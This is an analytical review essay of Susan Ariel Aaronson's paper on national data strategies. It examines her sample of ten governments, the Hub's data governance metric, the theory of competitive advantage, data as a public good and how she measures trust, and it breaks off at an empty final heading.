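# Susan Ariel Aaronson's "A Future Built on Data": national data strategies, competitive advantage and trust

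## The paper, and what counts as a national data strategy

Susan Ariel Aaronson's *A Future Built on Data* compares national data strategies, the plans in which governments set out what role data should play in their economies and societies. Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, where she directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (the Hub), a research institute that maps how governments manage and regulate data. She is also a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which published the paper in June 2022. Her draft, dated 13 January 2022, covers the same ten governments and makes much of the same argument, but is in places more explicit about method.

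Governments have long written strategies for economic growth and for particular technologies, but data strategies are more recent. The European Commission adopted a communication on the data-driven economy in 2014, Japan issued a plan for public and private use of data in 2017, and most of the documents in the comparison date from 2020 or 2021. Aaronson suggests that officials may want to encourage responsible use of data to support development, or to help national firms specialise in exporting data-driven services. They may also want to reassure investors, lenders and citizens that the government will support innovation and guard against harms such as the loss of privacy. On this account, a strategy is partly a signal, and a government can publish one without doing much else.

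Her five questions are these:

- Which nations have developed data strategies?
- What types of data do the strategies discuss?
- Does the government seek to build trust in its handling of data and in data-driven industries?
- What are its priorities, and do they match the advice on innovation strategies that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, gave in 2010?
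- Which nations use their strategies to seek competitive advantage, meaning national conditions that help their firms win in an industry?

Aaronson deliberately does not assess whether the strategies work, because many of the documents were new when she wrote. She therefore counts countries that published a plan, regardless of what came of it.

### From data governance to data strategy

National data strategies are one part of data governance. Aaronson follows the World Bank's 2021 report on data, which divides data governance into strategic planning, making rules and standards, building compliance and enforcement mechanisms, and producing the learning and evidence that governments need to deal with new problems. Her paper concerns only strategic planning, which a country can do well while neglecting enforcement, or the reverse.

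Aaronson credits the OECD with defining a national data strategy as a plan or vision for increasing the supply, use and reuse of data of various types, in public and private hands, within the country's norms and laws. But the definition may well be her own wording. Her January draft has nearly the same sentence without crediting the OECD, and in both versions the footnote to the passage cites an OECD web page on national AI policies and gives Singapore's AI strategy as its example.

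Her definition of a data strategy is also very wide. A strategy can deal with a single type of data, so a plan for opening up government records would qualify. She therefore narrows the group to strategies that express the country's vision for data "in the economy and polity". This test decides most cases, but she does not specify how broad the vision has to be. The draft also excludes plans for protecting data as a national security asset, which the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had all issued.

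The count excludes two related kinds of document. The first is a strategy for public data, meaning data that government collects, holds or funds, or that is in the public domain. One example is the U.S. government's *Federal Data Strategy*, which has a mission statement and ten principles to guide how federal agencies manage and use data. The White House budget office wrote it with nearly two dozen agencies. *Reviving and Reimagining the Federal Data Strategy for Mission Success* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes it as the country's first government-wide data strategy. Because its subject is the conduct of government, it doesn't count as a national data strategy on Aaronson's test, and the United States has none. The second kind is guidelines or plans for data sharing by private firms.

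Aaronson found strategies for public data in 28 of her 52 cases, guidelines for private sharing in eight, and national data strategies in ten. All ten governments with a national strategy except Switzerland also had one for public data, and four of them (the European Union, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom) had all three kinds of document. The other 19 governments with a public data strategy had planned for their own data but not, on her reading, for data in the country at large.

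### The sample and the ten

The 52 cases are 51 countries and the European Union. According to the draft, the Hub's researchers chose them from the 90 countries in Tufts University's index of digital economies, and balanced the selection by region and World Bank income group. The index favours countries with some "digital prowess", which Aaronson defines as the ability to solve problems with data and to create new or more efficient data-driven goods and services. Countries with hardly any digital economy had little chance of being selected, so the share among all the world's governments was probably lower than the sample's 19 per cent (ten out of 52).

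The table lists the ten, with the main documents that Aaronson used for each.

| Government | Main documents | Public-data strategy | Guidelines for private sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Discussion paper and fact sheet, 2021 | Yes | No |
| China | Informatization strategy for 2006–2020; five-year plans | Yes | No |
| European Union | Communications of 2014 and 2017; data strategy of 2020 | Yes | Yes |
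| Germany | Federal data strategy, 2021 | Yes | No |
| Japan | Declaration of 2017; plans of 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | National Strategy for Data and AI, 2020 | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Smart Nation plan, 2018 and 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Digital New Deal, 2020–2021 | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | Digital Switzerland strategy, 2020 | No | No |
| United Kingdom | National Data Strategy, 2020 | Yes | Yes |

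Australia is the weakest entry. Aaronson relied on a fact sheet from May 2021 and a discussion paper from July 2021, and she quotes the fact sheet's promise that the strategy "will outline a clear vision". So the Australian government had announced a strategy and circulated a draft for comment. South Africa had published a draft policy on data and cloud computing the same year, yet she places it with Vietnam among the countries still debating such a statement. Some looseness is excusable because a strategy, unlike a law, has no moment of enactment. But on the paper's evidence Australia and South Africa look much alike, and she counts only Australia as having a strategy.

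With China, the difficulty is the type of document. Aaronson's comparison tables list the informatization strategy for 2006–2020 and a five-year plan for informatization, the Chinese term for spreading information technology through the economy and the state. But most of her quotations come from the general five-year plan for economic and social development that China adopted in 2021. That plan mentions data 69 times and treats it as a factor of production alongside the traditional ones, so it contains a vision of a kind, but data is only one of its many subjects. China's 2015 action plan for big data would have been the more natural choice. Aaronson mentions it but does not include it in her tables.

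The same doubt applies, less strongly, to South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. South Korea's Digital New Deal was a programme for economic recovery from the pandemic and included a large data project, while Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Switzerland are general digitalisation plans. Aaronson's figure of one-fifth depends on how she defines a national data strategy. If only finished strategies with "data" in the title counted, just the European Union, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom would qualify, which is five of 52, or about 10 per cent. A looser definition could raise the count above ten, because other countries also have general digital plans.

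(Japan's dates are muddled too. The introduction puts the country's data strategy in December 2021 and the annex puts it in December 2020, while the table that lists Japan among the ten carries the date August 2021. The declaration of 2017 might have qualified Japan in any case.)

### Wealth, democracy and digital prowess

Aaronson writes in her executive summary that all ten governments have high levels of digital prowess. The body of the paper is more reliable on this point. There she makes a "prominent exception" of Saudi Arabia and cites the Tufts index in a footnote as support.

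In the summary, Aaronson also reports a correlation between income, democracy, digital prowess and data governance, but she gives no coefficient or test. In the body, she claims only "some correlation" among income, digital prowess and the issuing of strategies, and leaves out democracy. The ten cases with a strategy are all high-income except China, which the World Bank classed as upper-middle-income, and all are democracies of some sort except China and Saudi Arabia. Establishing a correlation would also require the same facts about the 42 cases without a strategy, which Aaronson does not tabulate. High income looks close to a precondition for having a strategy in 2021, but many of the cases without one are rich democracies, among them Canada, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and the United States.

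In January 2022, Aaronson told her university's student newspaper that richer nations such as the United States did not consistently score high on data governance as a whole, and that national histories, including past invasions of privacy, could matter much more than wealth (The GW Hatchet, *Elliott School researchers updating international data governance map*, 2022). Her remarks and the link with wealth can both be true, since a loose association with income allows for large exceptions, but her counts cannot show whether wealth or national history has the stronger influence.

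### What a strategy is worth in the Hub's metric

The list of ten comes from a larger project, a metric of data governance that the Hub built in 2021. In *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance*, Aaronson, Struett and Zable describe the metric as the first of its kind. It has 26 yes-or-no indicators grouped into six attributes: strategic (plans), regulatory (laws), responsible (ethics and human rights), structural (government bodies and data portals), participatory (public consultation and expert advice) and international (agreements and shared rules). The regulatory and structural attributes have five indicators each, and the others have four.

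A country gets 1 for an indicator that it has in full and 0 otherwise. Its score on an attribute is the share of indicators present, times 100, and its overall score is the plain average of the six:

Overall score = (1/6) × the sum, over the six attributes, of 100 × (indicators present ÷ indicators in that attribute)

A national data strategy is one of the four strategic indicators, along with a strategy for public administration data, guidelines for private sharing and an AI strategy. Having one adds 25 points to the strategic attribute and 25/6, or about 4.2 points, to the overall score. A personal data protection law is one of five regulatory indicators and adds 20/6, or about 3.3 points, to the overall score. A published vision for data therefore adds slightly more to the score than a binding privacy law, because the strategic group has fewer indicators. Aaronson and colleagues did not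 intend this ranking. They regarded every indicator as essential and every attribute as equally important.

A national data strategy adds only about four points to a score, which is small given the spread of scores. Brazil scored 70.83 without a strategy and would have scored 75.00 with one. Japan had a strategy and scored 65.00, which would otherwise have been 60.83. The United States, which had no strategy, ranked 18th with 57.5. A strategy would have raised its score to 61.67 and moved it up one place at most, because the lowest score in the top 16, shared by Estonia, Canada and Switzerland, was 63.33. Seven of those 16 cases had a national data strategy. Singapore, China and Saudi Arabia also had one, but ranked below the United States.

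Having a strategy does not reliably indicate how good the rest of a country's data governance is, as the Hub measures it. Brazil did well because of its laws, institutions and public consultation. It had a law on human rights on the internet, the Marco Civil, and had recently set up a central committee on data governance.

Aaronson and colleagues had done no empirical analysis of the data set, and they ask readers not to treat the scores as a ranking of quality or effectiveness. They could not tell whether an ethical framework was "anything more than bluster". A zero means that the team did not find an indicator, but they could not be sure that it was missing. They searched in each country's official language, had several reviewers check the work, and hired experts to help with China and Latin America.

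The team also relied on what governments published online. Aaronson argues that countries have little incentive to hide their strategies. That is reasonable, but the method is more likely to give countries too much credit than to miss their strategies. If strategies are signals to investors and voters, governments have good reason to publish impressive ones, and a serious plan and a thin one get the same score on a yes-or-no indicator.

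The Hub has since revised the metric. The national data strategy is still one of four strategic indicators in a later version, according to *Global Data Governance Mapping*, a guide from Sweden's Quality of Government Institute. A strategy for data in "emerging digital ecosystems" has replaced guidelines for data sharing outside government, which have moved to the responsible attribute.

### Governments without a strategy

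Aaronson calls data strategies an important but not essential part of data governance. She notes that Brazil, Canada, Russia and the United States were large players in data-driven industries but had put forward no broad vision. The Hub's scores support her point. The United States led the world's data-driven economy without a national data strategy, and Brazil had fairly comprehensive data governance without one, though neither case shows whether a strategy would have helped.

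Aaronson does not try to explain why these four governments had no national data strategy. Her paper opens with Sherlock Holmes, but she concedes near the end that it cannot solve "the case of the missing data strategies". Indifference can be ruled out, because all four had a strategy for public data. Canada also had a proposal to draw on, since CIGI itself had published *A National Data Strategy for Canada* (2018), on the key elements and policy considerations of such a plan, four years earlier. Poverty may explain why some other countries had no strategy. In the Hub's second annual report, *Global Data Governance Mapping Project*, Struett, Zable and Aaronson found that lower- and middle-income countries tended to focus on laws and institutions rather than strategies and ethical guidelines. That could also explain Brazil's case, but not those of Canada and the United States.

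Aaronson criticizes the United States more sharply, but mostly for things other than its lack of a data strategy. When Aaronson and colleagues explained the American score in 2021, they pointed out that the country had no comprehensive federal law on personal data, no formal statement of its human rights responsibilities regarding data, and no standing advisory body on data protection or data-driven change with experts from outside government. They didn't mention the missing data strategy there, though they did note that India, which scored 26.7, had an AI strategy but no data strategy. They also judged that the United States performed well on the strategic attribute. By the lists in Aaronson's paper, it can have had at most two of the four strategic indicators, its strategy for public data and an AI strategy, so they must have meant that it performed well compared with others.

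The complaint grew stronger over the next few years but changed little in content. In George Washington University's *Data Governance Mapping Project Finds Most Countries Struggle to Govern Data* (2022), the Hub's findings present the United States as an example of a country whose data governance does not match its digital prowess. In the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *How to Regulate AI* (2023), Aaronson objected that American policymakers did not see data governance as a way to regulate AI. In the Hub's fourth annual report, which covered 68 countries and the European Union, the United States lagged far behind the other members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. George Washington University's *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024) again attributes this to the lack of a federal data protection law and of an agency to protect personal data. Aaronson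 says there that American policymakers "are not doing nearly enough to govern data effectively".

When Aaronson announced the same report in *Data Governance Mapping Project Year 4* (2024), she still urged policymakers in general to think systemically about their data governance institutions and strategies together. Her criticism of the United States, however, is that its institutions and laws are lacking, which is consistent with her 2022 view that a country can do without a strategy document.

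Most recently, in the CIGI article *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, Aaronson and Moreno argue that the United States is copying China's centralisation of data in the name of leadership in AI. They want Congress to forbid a unified data set on Americans, and they say that leadership abroad begins with protecting personal data at home.

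## National advantage and public benefit as aims of the strategies

Governments mainly want data to give their own firms a competitive advantage and to benefit the public. These aims can conflict because of how data differs from inputs such as oil or land.

Any number of people can use the same data at once without using it up. Doctors can study hospital records while a company trains a diagnostic program on them. Data is also hard to value, for reasons Aaronson gave in *Data is disruptive* (2021), a white paper for the Hinrich Foundation. Its value comes from what people do with it, much of it crosses borders without payment, and firms value it by private methods that outsiders cannot easily compare. A data set may be worth far more to society than to the firm that holds it. The firm can create value by sharing the data, but it can also profit by keeping others from using it.

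Keeping others out is attractive because of the data feedback loop, which Aaronson describes in *A Future Built on Data*:

1. People use a firm's product.
2. Their use produces data.
3. The firm improves the product with that data, often by means of AI.
4. The better product attracts more users, who produce more data.

A firm with an early lead can extend it this way, at least until more data no longer improves the product much. Aaronson adds that the loop probably leads firms to collect too much data.

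Aaronson treats the loop as much the same as a network effect, but the two work differently. A messaging service becomes more useful as a person's friends join it, even if the firm learns nothing from their data. A government could help a challenger by making the leading firm share its data, but that would not move users' friends to the challenger's service.

The loop also runs inside a firm, whose users can live anywhere. American companies had access to data from around the world, while China's strength was having more than 800 million mobile internet users at home. A government can increase its country's stock of data without starting such a loop in any domestic firm.

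### Comparative and competitive advantage

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why countries trade. A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce at a lower opportunity cost than others, that is, by giving up less of other things. Suppose a thousand workers in one country can produce either 10 units of cloud services or 10 of machinery, and a thousand in another can produce either 2 units of cloud services or 6 of machinery. The first country is better at both. But it gives up one unit of cloud services for each unit of machinery it produces, while the second gives up only a third of a unit. The second country therefore has the comparative advantage in machinery, and both can gain from trade.

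Michael Porter of Harvard Business School asked in 1990 why firms from certain countries win in certain industries. His answer, competitive advantage, rests on four national attributes:

- factor conditions: people, knowledge, capital, physical resources and infrastructure;
- demand conditions: how large the home market is and how sophisticated its buyers are;
- firm strategy, structure and rivalry: how firms in the country organise themselves and compete;
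- related and supporting industries: whether suppliers and competitors cluster nearby.

Porter thinks government should be a catalyst and a challenger that encourages or even pushes companies to do better. Almost every country has a comparative advantage in something, but a country can lack a competitive advantage in every industry its government cares about.

In the January draft of *A Future Built on Data*, Aaronson defines comparative and competitive advantage and chooses competitive advantage as her subject, but she does not use the terms consistently. The draft's title has "Competitive Advantage" on the first page and "comparative Advantage" on the second. In the body of the published version, she writes that six plans are meant to gain competitive advantage in data-driven sectors, but in the executive summary she describes the same six as the "sixty percent" of nations that want comparative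 advantage.

Aaronson's reason for setting Ricardo aside is also doubtful. She argues in a footnote, which dates his theory to 1787 instead of 1817, that it works badly for services because skills, infrastructure and regulation matter more there than supplies of resources. But Ricardo's argument was about relative costs of production, which skills and regulation also affect. The economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin later introduced the emphasis on resources. Her evidence may count against a narrow version of their theory, but not against the idea of opportunity cost.

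### Can a strategy help national firms win?

Aaronson does not set out the case for seeking advantage by strategy step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Data-driven services such as AI need data, skills and infrastructure.
2. Governments can supply these things or shape how firms obtain them.
3. So a strategy can help national firms win.

AI needs data, but not necessarily a large national stock of it. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that neither the United States nor China had a general advantage in data. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource", according to CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*. Records of online purchases, for example, are of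 little use for reading medical scans. Aaronson also expected AI to rely less on large pools of data over time. That forecast looks wrong so far, because the language models that followed needed enormous amounts of text, but much of that text came from the open web rather than from any national stock.

The CSET finding gives more support to the idea that governments can shape the supply of data. Imbrie and colleagues thought that policies for making data available and combining it might matter more than how much data a country has. Regulation can also shift advantage. In *Data Minefield?*, Aaronson gives the example of a country requiring companies to pay for personal data, though such a rule could just as easily raise costs for its own firms.

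Even if a government supplies the inputs, its own firms may not be the ones that gain. Foreign companies can use an open data set as easily as domestic ones, because use does not deplete it. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler, whom Aaronson cites in her draft, point out that a government could give only domestic firms generous access to its data, which would work as a subsidy. That would favour national firms but lose the wider benefits of openness.

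Country size complicates the argument further. In *Comparative Advantage in Digital Trade*, Deardorff (2017) tested five forms of digital trade against Ricardo's theory, from goods ordered online to cloud storage and applications. By Aaronson's account, he concluded that the theory did not fit the cloud services. Because platforms depend on network effects, Deardorff found it hard to tell whether a country succeeded through some inherent advantage or simply because it was large. If size is decisive, a strategy can do little for small countries such as Singapore or Switzerland. But size alone cannot be enough, since India had more than half a billion internet subscribers in 2018, second only to China, yet had none of the two dozen or so largest internet companies on the 2021 list that Aaronson used.

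In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), Paul Krugman objected to competitiveness as a national goal, arguing that nations do not compete as firms do. A firm that loses to its rivals can go out of business, but a country cannot, and its trading partners are also its customers and suppliers. Living standards depend mainly on a country's own productivity. A strategy might therefore help national firms win but leave the country worse off if the support cost more than it brought in. This objection applies less to Porter than to many governments, since he too held that productivity was the only meaningful measure of national competitiveness.

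One reply is that data may be a special case. Goldfarb and Trefler argue that policy can create an advantage that matters where there are economies of scale, local spillovers, or unusually high profits to capture. The feedback loop suggests that data-driven services could meet these conditions. But in August 2021 Aaronson warned governments hoping to prosper by controlling large supplies of data that researchers could not yet tell whether economies of scale and scope in data would yield competitive advantage. Ten months later, *A Future Built on Data* states that privileged access to data does provide a competitive advantage, but also that she could find no analysis of competitive advantage in data. Her earlier doubt is more convincing. The argument that data is special gives governments a reason to improve skills and access to data, which are useful anyway, but it doesn't show that they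 can produce winners.

### What the ten plans aim for

Aaronson compares the ten plans by nine aims. The table gives her published totals. The names come from the layout of the same table in the January draft, which did not yet have a column for open public data.

| Aim | Plans | Governments, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Increase skills | 10 | All ten |
| Encourage open public data | 8 | No column in the draft |
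| Data diversity (economies of scope, data sharing) | 7 | Australia, China, EU, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland |
| Trust | 7 | Australia, EU, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, UK |
| Build infrastructure | 7 | China, EU, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Switzerland |
| Competitive advantage | 6 | China, EU, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea |
| Favour domestic producers | 5 | EU, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
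| Economies of scale | 2 | China, EU |
| Spread data public goods abroad | 2 | Switzerland, UK |

These totals do not match the executive summary of *A Future Built on Data*, where Aaronson writes that all ten plans aim to expand the scale and variety of data, increase skills and build infrastructure. In the table, all ten plans aim to increase skills, but only seven aim for variety, seven for infrastructure and two for scale. In a 2023 CIGI paper proposing an international data-sharing agency, *Could a Global "Wicked Problems Agency" Incentivize Data Sharing?*, she cites the study as finding that seven countries sought economies of scale and scope, though by her table at most two could have sought both.

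The table isn't fully reliable either. In her annex, which describes each plan at more length, Aaronson says that Singapore's plan focuses on infrastructure, among other things, and encourages data sharing, but the table marks Singapore for neither. South Korea planned a "data dam" to collect data from public and private networks and combine it for use in AI. That sounds very much like a bid for scale, but South Korea has no mark for scale.

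It is also unclear what counts as seeking competitive advantage. The British government wanted a "world-leading data economy" and the German government wanted its country to lead the world in using data, yet neither country has a mark for this. Germany has a mark for favouring domestic producers, although its government promised in the same strategy to counter digital protectionism.

Aaronson concludes that the plans fit Porter's theory because the governments take their role as catalysts seriously, but the plans fit only part of it. Skills, data and infrastructure all belong to Porter's factor conditions, and none of her nine aims concerns rivalry among firms. Her list of policies for promoting advantage includes lax competition policy, which would weaken the rivalry that Porter thought essential. She concedes that some governments promise to favour particular firms or sectors when they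 should take a systemic approach.

### The EU, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Japan

The European Commission's 2020 plan comes closest to a workable strategy for advantage. The Commission wanted a single market for data, in which data would move freely among member states and make the EU "more competitive globally". It planned shared data spaces for important sectors, training for data professionals, and a regulation on data sharing, with intermediaries to help people exercise their privacy rights. It also focused on data from connected industrial equipment. Some obstacles to pooling European data were legal, such as national rules requiring local storage, and the EU could change these. It was less certain that European firms would be the ones to profit. Aaronson reported in 2021 that Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted European data "used for European companies".

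Singapore could not rely on the amount of data it had at home. In its 2018 Smart Nation plan, the government concentrated on retraining workers, keeping regulation globally competitive and helping firms to use intellectual property "for competitive advantage". This is sensible, since a small country can still train people and write good rules. Aaronson also sees a regional focus in the strategy, but she bases this on a web page of the AI for Good programme, not on the plan.

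Saudi Arabia's strategy has the most precise goals. By 2030, the government wanted about 40 percent of the workforce trained in basic data and AI literacy, some 5,000 experts, about 300 start-ups, a top-10 place in an open data index and a top-20 place for peer-reviewed publications. Aaronson objects that the government never explains in the plan how it would reach these goals. None of the targets measures whether Saudi firms win customers abroad, so the country could meet all five and still have no competitive advantage in Porter's sense.

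Aaronson finds Japan's approach confusing. In 2019 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for medical, industrial, traffic and other anonymous data to flow freely across borders, and the government pledged to pursue "data free flow with trust". In June 2021 it also published an industrial strategy for semiconductors and digital business, which aimed to make Japan Asia's main base for data centres and to foster domestic cloud companies. Aaronson says Japan is seeking advantage "through both openness and protectionism" and wants to practise server localization. But in the passages she quotes, the government says only that it would encourage companies to put data centres in Japan. It could do that without forbidding data to leave, so the two policies are easier to reconcile than she suggests.

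Aaronson discusses both this industrial strategy and Japan's national data strategy in the annex, but of the two she lists only the industrial strategy as a source for her comparison table. Japan's mark for favouring domestic producers may therefore be weak evidence about its data strategy.

### Data as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that people can use without depleting it and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Markets undersupply such goods because sellers cannot make every user pay. Data only partly fits this definition because, as Aaronson acknowledges in the 2023 CIGI paper, use does not deplete it but holders can exclude people from it through prices, intellectual property rights and other rules.

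In *A Future Built on Data*, Aaronson uses the term "public good" more loosely. Data has a "public good function" when people analyse it to deal with problems such as climate change or disease. A firm's closely guarded data could serve that purpose under the right agreement. The strict definition makes the conflict between national advantage and public benefit easier to see, because a firm or country keeps an advantage from its data by excluding others, and that exclusion stops the data from being a public good.

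Aaronson says that very few policymakers see data as a public good, and she names the German and Swiss plans as exceptions. The German case is well supported, since the government promised to try out data sharing "as a global public good" with Africa and Asia. It also examined how trade secrets can prevent sharing and favour monopolies, because a firm that keeps its algorithm secret gains control over the data the algorithm analyses.

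Switzerland is a weaker example because nothing Aaronson quotes from its plan treats data as a public good, and its government was looking into reducing its dependence on large foreign cloud providers. The government did want an internationally coordinated data policy, and Aaronson says it was interested in helping other countries build data-driven economies. The United Kingdom is a stronger example because it pledged to support open data, use big data in development work, and cooperate with the Red Cross and the United Nations on handling data from crisis areas safely. The draft's table marks Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not Germany, for spreading public goods abroad.

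Another of Aaronson's tables, which compares the plans with the OECD's priorities for innovation strategies, gives a much higher count. In it, seven of the ten plans apply innovation to "global and social challenges", while those of Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea do not. The count is higher mostly because the category is wider, since a government can use data to address social problems at home without sharing any of it abroad. But Aaronson explains the three negative results by saying that these governments did not discuss data as a global public good, which is a narrower test. South Korea planned digital health and caregiving services, and would surely have passed the wider one. The comparison shows little else, because all ten plans meet the OECD's other four priorities: empowering people, innovation in firms, creating knowledge and better governance. Saudi Arabia's result for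 governance is marked "Yes but vague".

### The "Wicked Problems Agency"

In 2023 Aaronson proposed a "Wicked Problems Agency", a cloud-based international organisation meant to get more public benefit from data that firms and governments keep to themselves. The name refers to problems, such as climate change and global poverty, that nobody knows how to solve without creating new ones. Firms and other holders would list data that might be useful. The agency's scientists would assess it, rent what they needed, protect it from theft and analyse it. Holders would keep control of their data and receive payment and good publicity.

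The OECD estimates the benefits of access to public-sector data at 0.1 to 1.5 percent of GDP, or 1 to 2.5 percent with private data included, though Aaronson treats such estimates with caution. She would rather see firms paid to share data than forced to, because forced sharing could weaken their incentive to innovate. She cites a theoretical model by Jan Kraemer and Shiva Shekhar in which mandatory sharing increases competition in a secondary market but makes the leading firm innovate less in its main market.

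Aaronson sees many obstacles to data sharing. Governments regard data as a national asset, while firms regard it as their property. Some firms do not know what data they hold. In a leaked document, Facebook staff admitted that they could not fully control or explain how their systems used data. Sharing personal data would also require reliable anonymisation, which she calls "a big if". The public is divided as well. In a 2021 survey of 2,000 Americans, between half and three-quarters were willing to share data from their own connected devices for public benefit, but they trusted government with it less than they trusted universities, non-profits and health-care institutions.

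Aaronson concedes in the CIGI paper that the agency could not change the basic economics of data or stop policymakers from treating it as a sovereign and commercial asset. At best, the agency might slowly weaken data nationalism by creating another market for some of the data. Renting data requires setting a price, and she had explained in 2021 why data is hard to value. She does not say how the agency would set its prices or who would fund the agency.

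## Trust: how the paper measures it and whether advantage depends on it

Aaronson counts seven of the ten plans as aiming to build trust and six as aiming to gain competitive advantage. She thinks the two aims are connected, because people who distrust firms and governments may withhold the data that a digital economy needs. This claim is hard to test, partly because she uses "trust" for several different things.

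### What Aaronson means by trust

In the January draft of *A Future Built on Data*, Aaronson defines trust as "policies and practices designed to promote confidence, reliability, credibility and security online". This describes what governments and firms do, whereas trust ordinarily means an attitude, people's willingness to rely on someone. Under the draft's definition, a government that adopted every such policy would have trust even if its citizens did not trust it.

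Elsewhere in the draft she calls trust "a leap of faith", which is closer to the ordinary sense. She drops the definition in the published version, where she describes trust as something people use to reduce complexity and manage risk, and adds that online trust has no single definition.

Researchers measuring trust need a narrower definition. In *Trust and cooperative behavior*, Bauer, Keusch and Kreuter define it as one party's expectation that another will behave in a preferred way in a particular situation. For example, a patient may expect a hospital to keep her records confidential but not expect the same of an advertiser.

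Trust is different from trustworthiness, which is whether the trust is deserved. Aaronson suggests that China's laws against misusing personal data, which bind firms but exempt the government, may lead citizens to think the government is a trustworthy controller of data. If so, trust in the government could rise without the government accepting any new limits on itself.

### Counting the plans that mention trust

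Aaronson searched each plan for the words "trust", "trusted", "trustworthy" and "reliable", and asked whether the government treated trust as an objective. She found that Australia, the European Union, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did. Anyone can repeat the search, but deciding what counts as an objective takes judgement, and she gives no rule for it. Some matches may not concern trust, since "reliable" might describe a broadband connection. She read some plans in translation and concedes that she may have missed a focus on trust as a result.

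A word search fits poorly with the draft's definition, under which she should have looked for policies. The difference matters for several countries.

Australia passed Aaronson's test for trust. In its 2021 fact sheet and discussion paper, the government planned to improve access to data, arrange more sharing, manage data better as an asset and work more closely with business. Its most concrete instrument was the Consumer Data Right, which lets customers have a company pass their data to another provider. The government wanted to build on this scheme and promote it abroad, partly to help Australian technology companies grow there. Aaronson presents Australia as an example of how democracies build trust through consultation, and quotes as evidence the statement that Australians "must feel comfortable their Government respects and secures their data appropriately". That statement expresses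 the idea of trust without using any of her four search words, though they may well appear elsewhere in the documents.

The British government said outright that it wanted to build up its data economy "while ensuring public trust in data use". Its strategy had four pillars: better data, better skills, data that is available and protected across borders, and responsible use. It hoped for gains in productivity, jobs, research, public services and fairness, and it gave unusual attention to charities, which could use better data to find the people most in need. It also sought "data adequacy" from the EU, a formal decision that a country protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there freely. Adequacy depends on the quality of a country's legal protection, so it concerns whether the country is trustworthy more than whether people trust it.

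South Korea fails the paper's test for trust because its translated documents never mention building trust. President Moon Jae-in announced the Digital New Deal in June 2020, with plans to digitalise industry, expand digital infrastructure and skills, make cities and logistics safer, and support contactless services. The government would standardise the pooled data in the "data dam" and remove personal identifiers before developers could use it for AI. Moon described removing personal information as a safeguard, and Aaronson herself calls the result "a trustworthy process and platform".

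China also failed, as Aaronson found no mention of trust in its plans, a point she discussed with Professor Henry Gao by email. But she notes that the plans share some objectives, such as safety and security, with a U.S. government agency's list of the building blocks of trustworthy AI. She also cites David De Cremer's analysis that trust in China serves mainly to protect people and make them feel safe. In its 2021 plan, the government promised a single national platform for opening up public data, more sharing of population, company and geographic records, a national system of big data centres, and large supercomputing centres. It also promised to supervise internet platforms more closely and crack down on monopolies. Aaronson reads this partly as fear of China's largest technology firms, which probably knew more about Chinese consumers than the Communist Party did.

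Saudi Arabia is the clearest failure on trust. Aaronson found nothing in its plan about how the government would create it, although officials were preparing rules on data privacy and freedom of information.

With only ten plans, each reclassified country changes the result by ten percentage points. Counting South Korea raises the share from 70 to 80 percent, and counting China as well raises it to 90. A generous reader could also include Saudi Arabia, since Aaronson lists personal data protection among the policies that build trust. All ten plans would then pass, and the test would be no use for distinguishing between them. A strict reader might instead drop Singapore, whose government wrote of sharing data in "a trusted environment" but didn't make trust a goal in itself in the passages she quotes. The 70 percent figure is best taken as the share of governments that used the vocabulary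 of trust.

*A Future Built on Data* also contains two mistakes about China. Aaronson writes that "not one nation" discussed immersive technologies such as virtual reality, but her annex lists virtual reality among the sectors the Chinese government chose to focus on in its 2021 plan. She also writes that Chinese documents never mention the need for shared rules, but a page earlier she quotes the government's 2006 promise to "vigorously participate in the research and formulation of related international norms". She probably added the claim about shared rules in revision, since it is not in the January draft. Neither mistake changes the count for trust, but in both cases she overlooked something in the documents, so she could have overlooked something about trust as well.

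### From trust to advantage

Aaronson does not lay out her argument about trust in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. People and firms share data only with recipients they trust.
2. A data-driven economy needs them to share it.
3. Governments can raise trust through policy.
4. So a government that raises trust improves its firms' chances of winning in data-driven industries.

In the draft, Aaronson adds an economic reason to think that trust matters in trade. Buyers of services often cannot tell beforehand which provider is better, so they may rely on reputation. She also cites research linking higher trust with more effective policies and better economic results. She concludes that scholars of competitive advantage, including Porter, whom she names, had missed trust. This is a little unfair to Porter, because his theory already has a place for trust. Home demand is one of his four national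 attributes, and it includes people's willingness to use data-driven services.

The published version no longer contains the criticism of Porter. In it, Aaronson mostly reports that policy makers believe trust is essential. This is easier to defend than the claim that trust is essential, because government plans are good evidence of what governments want to be seen to believe. But in her conclusion she writes that many policy makers "understand" that they cannot succeed without trust, which implies that they are right.

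Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth does not follow. Australians who trust Australian law may share more data with American platforms that obey it, as well as with Australian firms. Trust would give national firms an advantage only if customers trusted them more than their foreign rivals, or if foreign governments gave those firms better access to data. Britain sought such access through its bid for adequacy, which would let British firms keep receiving Europeans' data without extra legal safeguards.

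The second step is too broad as well. Firms collect much of their data as people use their services, often without those people deciding to share it. Trust matters more where people or companies can easily refuse, for example when researchers ask for medical records or a manufacturer asks its competitors to pool machine data.

### Attitudes and behaviour

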